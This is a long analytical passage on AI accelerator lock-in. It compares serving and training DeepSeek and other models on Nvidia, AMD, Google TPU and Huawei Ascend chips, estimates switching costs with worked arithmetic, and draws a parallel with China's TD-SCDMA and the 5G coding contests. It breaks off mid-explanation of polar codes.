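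Huawei announced support for V4 on its Ascend 950PR and 950DT within hours of the release. According to Shan and colleagues, only Huawei's platform, CANN, and CUDA worked properly on day 0. For V3 and R1, a little over a year earlier, only CUDA had. Between those releases, in September 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp launched with Ascend support, and the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon also had versions ready, according to Tom's Hardware.

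The evidence for first-day speed on Huawei's chips is weaker than for Nvidia's and AMD's. Shan and colleagues ran the Nvidia and AMD chips themselves but relied on Huawei's published guide and timing profile for Ascend. The guide gives the time for one decode step, not tokens per second, so users must calculate the speed from the number of tokens they get per step. That number varies with speculative decoding, in which the model drafts several tokens with little compute, checks them all in one pass and keeps the correct ones. Huawei's choice avoids promising a speed that depends on the user's text, but it makes comparison harder. DeepSeek also had few of the new chips at first. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned throughput would be limited until 950PR systems shipped in quantity in the second half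 of the year.

Almost all of these figures come from one firm, SemiAnalysis, which depends on the suppliers for help. Nvidia and AMD engineers wrote many of the benchmark's set-ups, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent two GB300 racks when SemiAnalysis's own were down. The code and set-ups are public, so a supplier that disputes a result can rerun it.

### The kernels behind AMD's hundredfold gain

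When AMD's chip had no kernel for one of V4's operations, PyTorch used generic steps instead, and the chip spent most of its time moving data to and from memory. Almost all of AMD's gain came from replacing these generic steps.

| Stage | What AMD's engineers changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First update after release | Several of the easiest fallbacks | The largest percentage gain of the whole period |
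| A few days later | Experts in FP4 instead of FP8; new kernels for sparse attention | The chip reads half as many bytes for each expert's weights |
| Next | A kernel for mHC, V4's scheme for passing information from layer to layer | The step runs in every layer; with many users, the MI355X overtook Nvidia's older H200 |
| Soon after | A kernel that works out which stored entries each new token may look at | Less waiting before each attention step |
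| 19 May | The last fallbacks, including a second rewrite of the attention kernel | The chip could serve up to 1,024 requests at once |

SGLang's developers report that their fused kernel for compressing V4's cache runs more than ten times as fast on an Nvidia H200 as a simple PyTorch version. The fused kernel goes to main memory twice, while the PyTorch version goes five times and often takes longer than the attention step it feeds.

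The other kernel selects the entries that matter for the next token, from about 256,000 candidates when the prompt is a million tokens long. Sorting them all can take more than 100 microseconds, while a kernel that only finds the cut-off takes about 15. About half of V4-Pro's 61 layers need this step, so the difference is around 2.5 milliseconds per token, out of the 10 milliseconds available at 100 tokens per second.

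The hundredfold gain came as much from AMD's low starting point as from the engineering. AMD began with almost nothing tuned for V4, so each new kernel helped a lot. Nvidia's chips started from a much better position and still improved. The throughput of a B300 running SGLang tripled in less than a week. Shan and colleagues found that, at 50 tokens per second per user, the B200 running vLLM went from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on day 0 to nearly 500,000 on 5 June, counting the power used by the whole data centre. At 2.17 kilowatts per chip, that is an increase from about 650 to nearly 1,100 tokens per second per chip, from software alone.

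A rival therefore has to catch up with software that keeps improving. In June, the MI355X running vLLM was still far behind Nvidia's chips running vLLM, partly because AMD had focused on ATOM, which had no production customers. In August, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compared the MI355X with the B200 on long, multi-step agent jobs. The MI355X fell behind when many users shared the chips, despite having 1.5 times as much memory. SemiAnalysis attributed this to the AMD kernels that spread requests and experts over several chips.

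Shan and colleagues estimate that thousands of engineering hours went into tuning V4. Few models attract that much attention, so V4 probably shows how fast the gap can close when several companies want to close it. A less popular model could stay at its first-day performance on AMD chips for much longer.

### The gap that stays after tuning

A chip's speed on a given model depends on the best speed the hardware allows, H, and on the share of it that the software achieves, U. Two chips, A and B, compare as follows:

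speed_A / speed_B = (H_A / H_B) × (U_A / U_B)

Engineers can bring the second ratio close to 1 by writing better kernels, but the first changes only when someone buys different chips. New software made the MI355X more than 100 times as fast, so the day-0 software must have reached less than 1% of the speed the hardware allows.

**TPUs.** In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues compared Google's Ironwood TPU with the B200 and B300 on the model Qwen3.5 397B. All the chips ran the model in FP8, without speculative decoding, and each handled both prefill and decode. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost about $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300.

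Ironwood's advantage is mostly its price. Nvidia's chips produced more tokens per chip across most of the curve. Ironwood did best at 20 tokens per second per user, where it produced 5% more tokens per chip than the B200 and 50% more per dollar, which implies that a B200 costs about 43% more per hour in SemiAnalysis' cost model. At that speed, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, compared with 3.75 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

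The comparison left out two of Nvidia's strengths. Nvidia's chips still lead when they run the model in FP4, with some loss of quality, because Ironwood has no FP4 circuits. That is a hardware gap, and Google's next inference chip, the TPU 8i, has those circuits. The GB300 rack also had about 30% better performance per dollar than Ironwood at moderate response times when it ran prefill and decode on separate chips. This looks more like a software gap, because Google has served its Gemini models that way for years but began preparing a version for outsiders only a couple of months before the test.

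A third disadvantage is that many models' attention heads are narrower than Ironwood's 256-wide grid. Llama 3 8B, whose heads are 128 wide, can use at most half of the grid in its attention step, and a model with 64-wide heads can use at most a quarter. Software can recover some of the losses around this step. For example, Google's engineers rearranged the cache of keys and values, which had been half padding for some models. This doubled the usable cache and raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 simultaneous requests.

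**Ascend.** On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, a successor to V4-Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950DT (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek's engine, DeepInfer, runs on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and the project's charts cover both under the same settings, with 64 chips sharing the experts and the same assumptions about prompt length and speculative decoding. The table uses a columnist's readings of these charts, published in 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. Speed per user is the total divided by the number of users.

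| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens/s (per user) | Nvidia B200, tokens/s (per user) | Ascend total as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 (338) | 2,900 (363) | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 (294) | 5,600 (350) | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 (213) | 10,500 (328) | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 (131) | 17,900 (280) | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 (71) | 23,800 (186) | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 (39) | 27,600 (108) | 36% |

With eight users per chip, the Ascend nearly matches the B200 because neither chip is busy. No large service would run so few users per chip, since each token would cost too much. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's live service on Ascend gives each user about 138 tokens per second, with prompts that average 98,000 tokens. The columnist concluded that DeepSeek runs about 64 users per chip and that the right Ascend-to-B200 ratio is therefore 47%.

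That ratio overstates the Ascend chip's relative performance, because 64 users on a B200 would each get answers twice as fast. At 138 tokens per second for each user, a B200 could serve about 190 users and a 950DT about 60. Interpolating from the table, the B200 would then produce about 26,000 tokens per second and the Ascend chip about 8,300, or 32% as much. DeepSeek's revenue figures give a similar ratio of 37%. According to *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026), an Ascend chip at 80% load earns 117.9 yuan an hour, and an unnamed competitor's chip, probably the B200 or GB200, earns 318.1. The Ascend figure assumes DeepSeek's lower, off-peak prices, so it understates what a chip earns at busy times.

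Most of the remaining gap comes from hardware. 赵 reports that after a November update, DeepSeek's attention kernels used 98.5% of the Ascend chip's available computing power in prefill and 86.1% in decode, and that traffic between chips reached 90 to 95% of the physical limit. Better kernels could raise these figures only a little, although the code around them may still improve. DeepSeek says the public version is up to 5% slower than the one it uses, because it lacks some hand-written assembly code.

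The gap between the chips' specifications is wider than the gap in DeepSeek's tests. 钛媒体 gives the 950DT 804 TFLOP/s in FP8, 18% of the B200's 4,500. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950 chips equal one Blackwell chip, and cites an estimate of four to one by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The ratio in DeepSeek's tests is closer to three to one because Blackwell can't use all its computing power for this work. During decode, chips often wait for memory, and the B200's memory is only about twice as fast as the 950DT's.

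Huawei could narrow the remaining gap with larger chips. According to Epoch AI, a single die can be at most about 850 square millimetres, so chipmakers now join several in one package and surround them with more memory. Blackwell has two large dies and eight stacks of memory. Users can only make up for this difference by buying more chips.

Comparisons across different models can hide the hardware gap. In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax announced that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens per second per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). A lighter model runs faster on any chip, so the result shows that M4 suits the 950DT without showing that the two chips are equally fast. Without a measurement of M4 on the GB300, nobody can tell how much of the speed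 comes from the model.

### When a switch pays for itself

A faster or cheaper chip is worth moving to only if the savings exceed the cost of the move. Let C be the one-off cost of porting and testing, s the saving per million tokens, V the number of tokens per month in millions, and T the number of months over which the saving lasts. Switching pays when:

C < s × V × T

The time to break even is C divided by the monthly saving, s × V. In a hypothetical example, two companies can each cut their bill by 20% by moving to another chip, and the port would cost each of them $800,000.

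| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Monthly saving (20%) | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Time to recover $800,000 | 2 months | 200 months, or almost 17 years |

The two companies have the same model, chips and switching cost. The large one should switch, but the small one is locked in because it would replace its chips several times before it recovered the cost.

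The 20% is realistic, since the TPU was 19% cheaper than the B200 at one point on the curve for Qwen. The difference was $0.041 per million tokens, so a company would have to process about 19.5 trillion tokens to recover $800,000. 钛媒体 puts DeepSeek's traffic at 155 trillion tokens a day. Most of those are repeated prompts that its cache handles cheaply, but even if only 3% were new, DeepSeek would recover the $800,000 in less than a week.

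T is the hardest number to estimate. In the six weeks after V4's release, better software cut both the electricity a B200 needed per token and the number of B200s needed for a given volume of tokens by about 40%. A rival chip that was 20% cheaper than the B200 on release day, and whose software did not improve, would have been about a third more expensive by June. A new chip stays cheaper only if its software improves as quickly as Nvidia's.

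Companies may also have to pay for porting more than once. If those in the example adopted a new model every six months and spent $800,000 on each port, only those with a bill above about $667,000 a month would gain. The cost also varies between models. Ibarra and colleagues expect a model whose dimensions suit the TPU to need weeks of tuning, and one whose dimensions don't to need new kernels before it can match its performance on Nvidia's chips.

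The published speeds are also an imperfect guide to s. SemiAnalysis' TPU tests used random prompts that share no text, whereas 97% of the input tokens in DeepSeek's live service come from its cache. A chip that is good at reading prompts loses much of its advantage in such a service. All of these measurements are for inference, so a developer can't use them to work out what it would save by training on another chip.

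### One port for many users

The small company in the example doesn't have to pay for the port if somebody else has already written it. Most of the V4 improvements that Shan and colleagues recorded, including AMD's, went into the main versions of vLLM and SGLang, so anyone with an MI355X could get the faster kernels by updating the software. The cost of the port, C, splits into a part that one organisation pays once and a part that every user pays, such as testing the new set-up and training staff. If the second part is $8,000 for the small company, its saving of $4,000 a month would cover that in two months, as fast as for the large company that pays for its own port.

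Chipmakers have a good reason to cover the shared part, since it helps them sell chips to all of these users. A model developer can also cover it, as DeepSeek did. Other companies with a 950DT can now start from DeepSeek's production code. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, this code already handles large-scale user traffic.

Older chips benefit too. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* is a guide to running V4-Flash on a single server with eight cards from Huawei's previous generation. It provides a ready-made software image, a start command, a link to weights already converted to an 8-bit format, and accuracy scores, including 88.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It gives little information on speed beyond a remark that one set-up exceeds 50 tokens per second, so a user can judge the expected accuracy from the guide but has to measure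 the cost per token.

A port helps fewer companies when it exists in only one engine. A company using vLLM on AMD chips got little from AMD's work in SGLang and would have to switch engines to benefit. Ports kept outside the main project, such as Huawei's plugin for vLLM, can also break when the engine's code changes.

Shared ports remove much of the switching cost for buyers who download a popular open model. A company could move V4 from Nvidia to Ascend without writing a kernel, although it would need about three Ascend chips to replace each B200. Shared ports help much less when a company has its own model. If the design is unusual, no chipmaker has tuned kernels for it and no other users will find the bugs, so the company has to pay for the whole port itself.

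## Developers who changed chips and what it took

Moving a popular open model to another company's chips for serving now often takes weeks. Training a new model on those chips is harder, and only a few developers have shown publicly that they can do it.

### Why training is harder to move than serving

A company that serves a model runs many separate copies of it. If one copy fails, the others keep running, and engineers can move users to a new chip a few at a time. In training, thousands of chips work on a single copy for weeks or months. They have to synchronize every update to the weights, so one slow or broken machine holds up the others.

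If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have about 27 failures a day. If each failure stopped the run for 20 minutes, the run would lose about nine hours a day. Operators keep spare machines to shorten these stops. Even so, when Tech Buzz China estimated how long a run on 50,000 Chinese chips would take, it assumed the cluster would make progress only 40 to 75% of the time.

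Training also needs kernels that serving doesn't. To serve a model, a chip only calculates forwards, multiplying a table of inputs X by the weights W to get Y. In training, it then has to trace the model's error backwards to work out how to change each weight. Let G record how much the error would change with each entry of Y. The chip calculates two more tables (ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places):

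- Effect of each weight on the error: Xᵀ × G
- Effect of each input on the error: G × Wᵀ

The chip uses the table for W to adjust the weights and passes the table for X back to the previous layer, where the process repeats. The backward pass adds two multiplications to the original one, and an ordinary matrix kernel can do all three. Special kernels, such as those for sparse attention, need separate backward versions, which a port made only for serving does not include.

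Memory is another difficulty. AdamW, a common method for updating weights, keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages, or 12 bytes per weight. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, so this takes about 19 terabytes. The weights alone would take 0.8 terabytes if they were all stored in FP4.

Different chips also give slightly different answers, because they can add numbers in different orders and the order affects rounding. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) cite studies that found accuracy differences of up to 9%, partly because of the hardware that served the model. In training, each update builds on the last, so a small fault can go unnoticed until the model has learned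 badly. Harmless rounding differences make such faults harder to spot.

For these reasons, Nvidia's lead is larger in training than in serving. Tech Buzz China estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about three times the serving throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but eight to ten times its training throughput.

### Anthropic on three kinds of chip

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs at the same time. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, explains some of the difficulties. Anthropic wants answers to be equally good on every chip, so its engineers have to check infrastructure changes on each platform. That summer the checks missed three faults, two of which occurred only on TPUs.

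In one case, a wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, so someone who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the answer.

The other TPU fault came from mismatched number formats. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. XLA converted some of the steps to 32 bits for speed. The steps then gave different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates.

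Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and, believing they had fixed the cause, removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate way of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic switched to an exact method, accepted a small loss of speed, and worked with Google's engineers on a fix.

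The remaining fault, which was unrelated to the type of chip, sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic wrote that the symptoms varied by platform and didn't point to a single cause, which slowed the search. A company that runs on three kinds of chip pays for this extra testing for as long as it keeps all three, in addition to the one-off cost of switching.

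Evidence on training is less direct. In the SemiAnalysis report *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs. They credit former Google engineers at Anthropic, who know both the TPU compiler and Anthropic's models and can write custom kernels. SemiAnalysis also described an Amazon campus, part of an expansion for Anthropic, that would hold just under a million Trainium2 chips.

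*TPUv7* also estimates how much Anthropic saves by training on TPUs. Training on Nvidia chips typically uses about 30% of their peak compute. At the price Anthropic probably pays Google, TPUs would match Nvidia's cost per useful calculation if Anthropic used only 19% of their peak. Patel and colleagues expect it to use 40%, which would make each useful calculation about 52% cheaper than on Nvidia chips (1 − 19/40). These are an outside firm's estimates, and Anthropic has not published its costs or said which chips trained which model.

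### DeepSeek's attempts on Ascend

DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed in 2025 to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* (2025), Chinese authorities persuaded the company to use the chips, but it ran into unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for serving.

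That account rests on a single *Financial Times* report, which DeepSeek had not confirmed. The complaint about slow links would be surprising if DeepSeek used Huawei's CloudMatrix384, whose links are fast for its compute, but it is not known which Ascend system DeepSeek used. Tom's Hardware also suggested that DeepSeek may have started working with CANN only that spring and had too little time. DeepSeek could give up on Ascend because, by the same account, it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips.

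By April 2026 Huawei's chips could serve DeepSeek's V4, but it is less clear which chips trained the model. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but training covers two very different stages. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training is shorter and teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of it is generating and scoring answers, which is similar to serving.

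In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had received about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China calculated that 16,000 chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's customer traffic and much of its post-training, but it found no proof that DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on them.

### Post-training V4 in Shenzhen

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is the most detailed public account of training a DeepSeek model on Ascend. It describes how a team outside DeepSeek, at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, post-trained V4-Pro on Huawei's CloudMatrix384 with Ascend 910C chips. This is apparently the project that the Shenzhen government announced in June, which used 1,000 chips according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

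The team taught the model operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. It used further pre-training and worked examples, both of which required the chips to run the full backward pass. The model's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The work tested Ascend's training software properly, but it started from a finished model and was much smaller than pre-training a model from scratch.

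With the published Ascend recipe, the chips spent only 11.67% of their peak compute on the model's own calculations. The team raised this to 34.22%, or 2.93 times as much. When it analysed where the time went, it found that:

- **Communication** took 52% of the chips' working time. Only about a seventh of that was traffic between experts. Most of the rest went on combining partial results and passing data between groups of layers.
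- **The backward pass of sparse attention** was the most expensive kernel, with 17% of the computing time. Its arithmetic units were busy less than 10% of the time, because the kernel mostly moved scattered data around.
- **Small operations** added up. One training step launched more than 206,000 kernels, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds.

Memory limited the possible remedies. The software treats each half of a 910C as a separate device with 64 gigabytes, and the run already used up to 55 of them. The team rejected a schedule that DeepSeek had used for its own training because it would have needed roughly twice the space for weights. The team moved the optimizer's data to CPU memory and fetched it back in pieces while the chips were calculating. It also merged small kernels and built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite the largest ones.

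After this work, the Ascend chips used as large a share of their peak as Nvidia chips typically do, but their peak is lower. A 910C can do about 780 TFLOP/s in BF16, and at 34% of that peak it delivers about 270. A GB200 at 30% would deliver about 750 in BF16, or 1,500 if the developer trained in FP8, which the 910C lacks. Nvidia's chip would do about 2.8 to 5.6 times as much useful work. Tech Buzz China's higher ratio of eight to ten also allows for failures and recovery time.

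An ordinary customer would probably start with the published recipe and get about a third of what the Shenzhen team achieved. The team's report explains most of the changes it made, which narrows that gap.

### Meituan and Zhipu

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model as large as V4-Pro entirely without Nvidia chips. According to the *LongCat-2.0* model card, the company trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens using "AI ASIC superpods," large groups of specialised AI chips, without ever having to go back to an earlier saved version. TechRadar reports that the company said it used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators, but XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces the usual count of 50,000 Ascend 910C chips to Chinese media and inferences made online.

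Meituan has not named the chip. Tech Buzz China argues that it was probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B, because Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800, and a 910C has 128. But the chip could still be a 910C. If Meituan counted each half of the chip as one device, as the Shenzhen team did, each device would have 64 gigabytes, which is also less than the H800 has. Meituan also thanked the makers of Huawei's communication library, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), which is another hint that the chip is Huawei's.

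The scale of the run is plausible. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its weights for each token. Each of these takes part in three multiplications during training, and each multiplication comes with an addition, which makes six operations:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Tech Buzz China assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak compute, the share Huawei reported for one of its Pangu models on about 6,000 Ascend processors. At that rate, 50,000 chips would have needed about 33 days for the run. Meituan's disclosures fit this estimate, but the company has not published the run's length, its share of peak compute or its failure rate. Meituan's success therefore shows that a Chinese cluster can complete a very large run, but not how much such a run costs.

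Meituan put a lot of engineering into reliability and into adapting LongCat-2.0 to its chips. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company made training calculations deterministic for an earlier model, so that the same inputs always gave exactly the same result. If a repeated calculation then gives a different answer, the hardware has corrupted the data. For LongCat-2.0, Meituan changed DeepSeek's sparse attention so that the chips read long, continuous stretches of memory instead of scattered entries. This is hardware-software co-design in the strict sense, but it did not tie the model to Chinese chips, and the model card directs GPU users to a ready-made recipe in SGLang.

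Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend. The evidence that it trained its large language models on Ascend is weaker. The Shenzhen team lists GLM-5 in passing among models whose post-training relied on software built for CUDA or TPUs. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) also describes training on Ascend, by China Telecom. But Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at serving models but struggling with training.

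### How little developers disclose

These cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, because most developers don't say what they trained on. Ríos and colleagues, at Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, examined the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in May 2026, using software to search each model's description, linked paper and code for signs of particular chips. They found none for at least 40% of the models. Of the 3,876 models in the final count, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia chips.

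The Nvidia figure may be somewhat too high. The software treated a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips, but the command "cuda" also appears in PyTorch code for AMD chips and in instructions for running a model that someone trained elsewhere. The survey counts small and very large models equally, so it doesn't show each chip's share of the world's training.

Ríos and colleagues found that Zhipu was the only well-known laboratory to name Ascend in its own training documents. They list DeepSeek as a company that reportedly trains on Ascend but has not said so in its model cards or technical reports. OpenAI has public links to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips but, like Anthropic, does not say which chips trained which model.

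Failed attempts to change chips are even less likely to become public than successful ones. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 became known only through the press, and other companies may have tried another chip and given up without the public learning of it. Published cases therefore make switching look easier than it is. Chinese companies may also keep successes secret, because saying that they train on Huawei chips could attract the attention of American officials.

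### DeepSeek's next model

DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) traces the story to a Chinese newspaper, *STAR Market Daily*, which cited several industry sources. DeepSeek has not announced such a plan.

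Shan and Patel forecast that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei's platform by 2028, perhaps by 2027. They base this partly on pressure from inside and outside the company to build on Chinese technology. The forecast could prove correct even if DeepSeek does no pre-training on Huawei's Ascend chips, since serving models on them could be enough to make them the larger part of its computing.

DeepSeek would need far more chips for pre-training. Using the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an example, Tech Buzz China estimated that 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips could complete the final run in about 49 days, compared with about five days for the same number of Nvidia GB300s. The final run is often a fifth or less of a new model's total computing, because developers also train many smaller versions to test ideas. Tech Buzz China therefore estimates that the whole programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend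 950-class chips for much of a year, or three to six times the number Liang reportedly mentioned.

Huawei may struggle to supply DeepSeek with chips. The 950DT, its chip for training, was not due until the last quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's chips also need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory of this kind, its total output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. DeepSeek would have to compete with Huawei's other customers for those chips.

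### What the cases have in common

| Developer | Reason to change | Help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investment from Google and Amazon, lower cost | Both investors; former Google engineers | Its own account of serving; outside estimates for training |
| DeepSeek, R2 | Pressure from Chinese officials | Not known | One newspaper report |
| DeepSeek, V4 serving | Limited access to Nvidia chips | Huawei | Public code and measured speeds |
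| Shenzhen team | Chinese drive for self-reliance | Huawei | Detailed technical report |
| Meituan | Limited access to Nvidia chips | Not known | Model card and blog, without efficiency figures |
| Zhipu | American trade blacklist since January 2025 | Huawei | Its own announcement, for an image model |

None of these developers seems to have switched simply because it found a cheaper chip. In China, American export rules often left developers with too few Nvidia chips or none, which removed much of the usual reason to stay with CUDA.

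Investors played a similar role for Anthropic. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Google and Amazon had put large sums into Anthropic early on, and that Anthropic had used their chips in return. He said Nvidia could not do the same at the time, and that his mistake was not understanding that venture capital could never fund such a company. According to *TPUv7*, Google accepted a non-voting stake capped at 15%.

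The engineers in these cases were also exceptional. Anthropic had people who knew the internals of Google's compiler, and the Shenzhen team studied individual kernels down to the microsecond. Even experienced Nvidia customers depend on expert help. Huang said that Nvidia assigns a very large number of engineers to AI laboratories, and that they often double the speed of a laboratory's software. A company that changes supplier loses this help and has to find other engineers.

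### Is Anthropic evidence against lock-in?

Patel used Anthropic as his main example of a company that had escaped CUDA. Huang replied that "Anthropic is a unique instance, not a trend," and that Google's and Amazon's chip sales would not be growing without it. Yet Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Ríos and colleagues list Meta as a user of Google and AMD chips. Huang is more convincing about how unusual Anthropic's circumstances were, because few companies have both suppliers willing to invest billions in them and the engineers to write kernels for three kinds of chip.

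Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic can also be seen as an early expense, like Nvidia's free CUDA tools, that the supplier would expect to recover once the customer is locked in. Anthropic now has kernels tuned for TPUs and has committed to a million of the newest chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that it is buying 400,000 of them for about $10 billion and renting the rest for about $42 billion.

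But Anthropic has working alternatives to Google's chips. It already runs the same models on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so if Google raised its prices, Anthropic could move some of its work without starting a port from scratch. Even the possibility of switching can save a company money. *TPUv7* estimates that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had used any TPUs, because Nvidia preferred to invest in OpenAI rather than lose some of its business. The same report says that smaller cloud companies with Nvidia as an investor have a strong incentive not to offer rival chips at all.

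Anthropic still depends on the supply of chips. If it lost access to its TPUs, it would have the software to run Claude elsewhere, but it could not quickly find hundreds of thousands of replacements while Nvidia's chips are also scarce, as Huang acknowledged in April. All three of Anthropic's suppliers are American, so its example is a poor guide for a customer whose chips come from a country that might cut it off.

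## What the telecom standards disputes show

Mobile networks are the precedent people cite most often for a country that comes to depend on foreign technology. In their April interview, Huang told Patel that policies like the ones Patel was defending had left the American telecommunications industry "policied out of basically the world," so that the United States no longer controlled its own telecommunications. Operators in Britain and the United States did find it hard to leave Huawei, mainly because of the equipment already on their masts and the closed interfaces between its parts. The contests over standards mattered less.

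### China's own 3G standard

A mobile standard fixes how phones and base stations exchange signals, so that one maker's phone works on another's network. In the late 1990s a Chinese state research academy, with technical help from Siemens, developed the 3G standard TD-SCDMA. 3GPP, the partnership of regional standards bodies that writes the global specifications, accepted it alongside the European standard, W-CDMA. According to Lee-Makiyama's *Subsidising Balkanisation*, the Chinese government wanted to depend less on Western companies and avoid paying them royalties.

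In 2004 China promised the United States that its operators could choose their own 3G technology. Two years later its telecoms ministry declared TD-SCDMA the national standard. In January 2009 the government licensed three 3G standards, one to each state-owned operator, and gave TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the largest. RCR Wireless' *China* (2009) described TD-SCDMA as the less mature technology. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) estimated that the network had cost about 188 billion yuan by the end of 2014. Phones and marketing brought the total to about 200 billion yuan, or $32 billion.

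The money created a home market. Ericsson, Motorola and Siemens all developed TD-SCDMA equipment, though only one operator would buy it. There were almost no exports, because other regions had already settled on other 3G standards and a foreign operator would have needed new base stations and phones to use the Chinese one. A Japanese company, IP-Mobile, committed to TD-SCDMA but left the market before launching a service. At home, China Mobile's network struggled with traffic from the messaging app WeChat. Regulators were reluctant to let operators deploy other technologies, and 4G did not reach China until 2013.

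Lee-Makiyama was arguing against Western subsidies for a new kind of network equipment, so he had reason to stress TD-SCDMA's failure. The standard also gave Chinese companies practice in writing standards and building whole networks, which probably helped them with 4G and 5G. But Huawei built its foreign business on equipment for the international standards.

The Chinese government can push Chinese companies to buy Ascend AI chips, much as it assigned China Mobile the TD-SCDMA 3G standard, but that gives a buyer in Brazil or Kenya no reason to want them. A Chinese model such as DeepSeek's V4 can spread abroad more easily than TD-SCDMA did because anyone can download it and run it on chips they already own, but this also makes it less useful for selling Ascend chips.

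### The 2016 contest over 5G codes

Radio noise corrupts some of the bits a phone receives. An error-correcting code adds extra bits that let the phone recover the damaged ones. The simplest code triples transmission time by sending every bit three times, and the phone takes the majority value. Better codes need far fewer extra bits, so the same spectrum carries more data.

By 2016 3GPP had to choose error-correcting codes for 5G. One candidate was LDPC (low-density parity-check), which Robert Gallager invented around 1960. An LDPC code consists of many checks, each covering only a few bits. The receiver revises its estimates of the bits until every check is satisfied. It can process many checks at once, so it decodes large blocks of data quickly.

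Another candidate was polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arikan introduced in 2009. Suppose a link loses half of the bits it carries, and the sender wants to transmit two bits, a and b. It sends two things:

- a + b, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ
- b on its own

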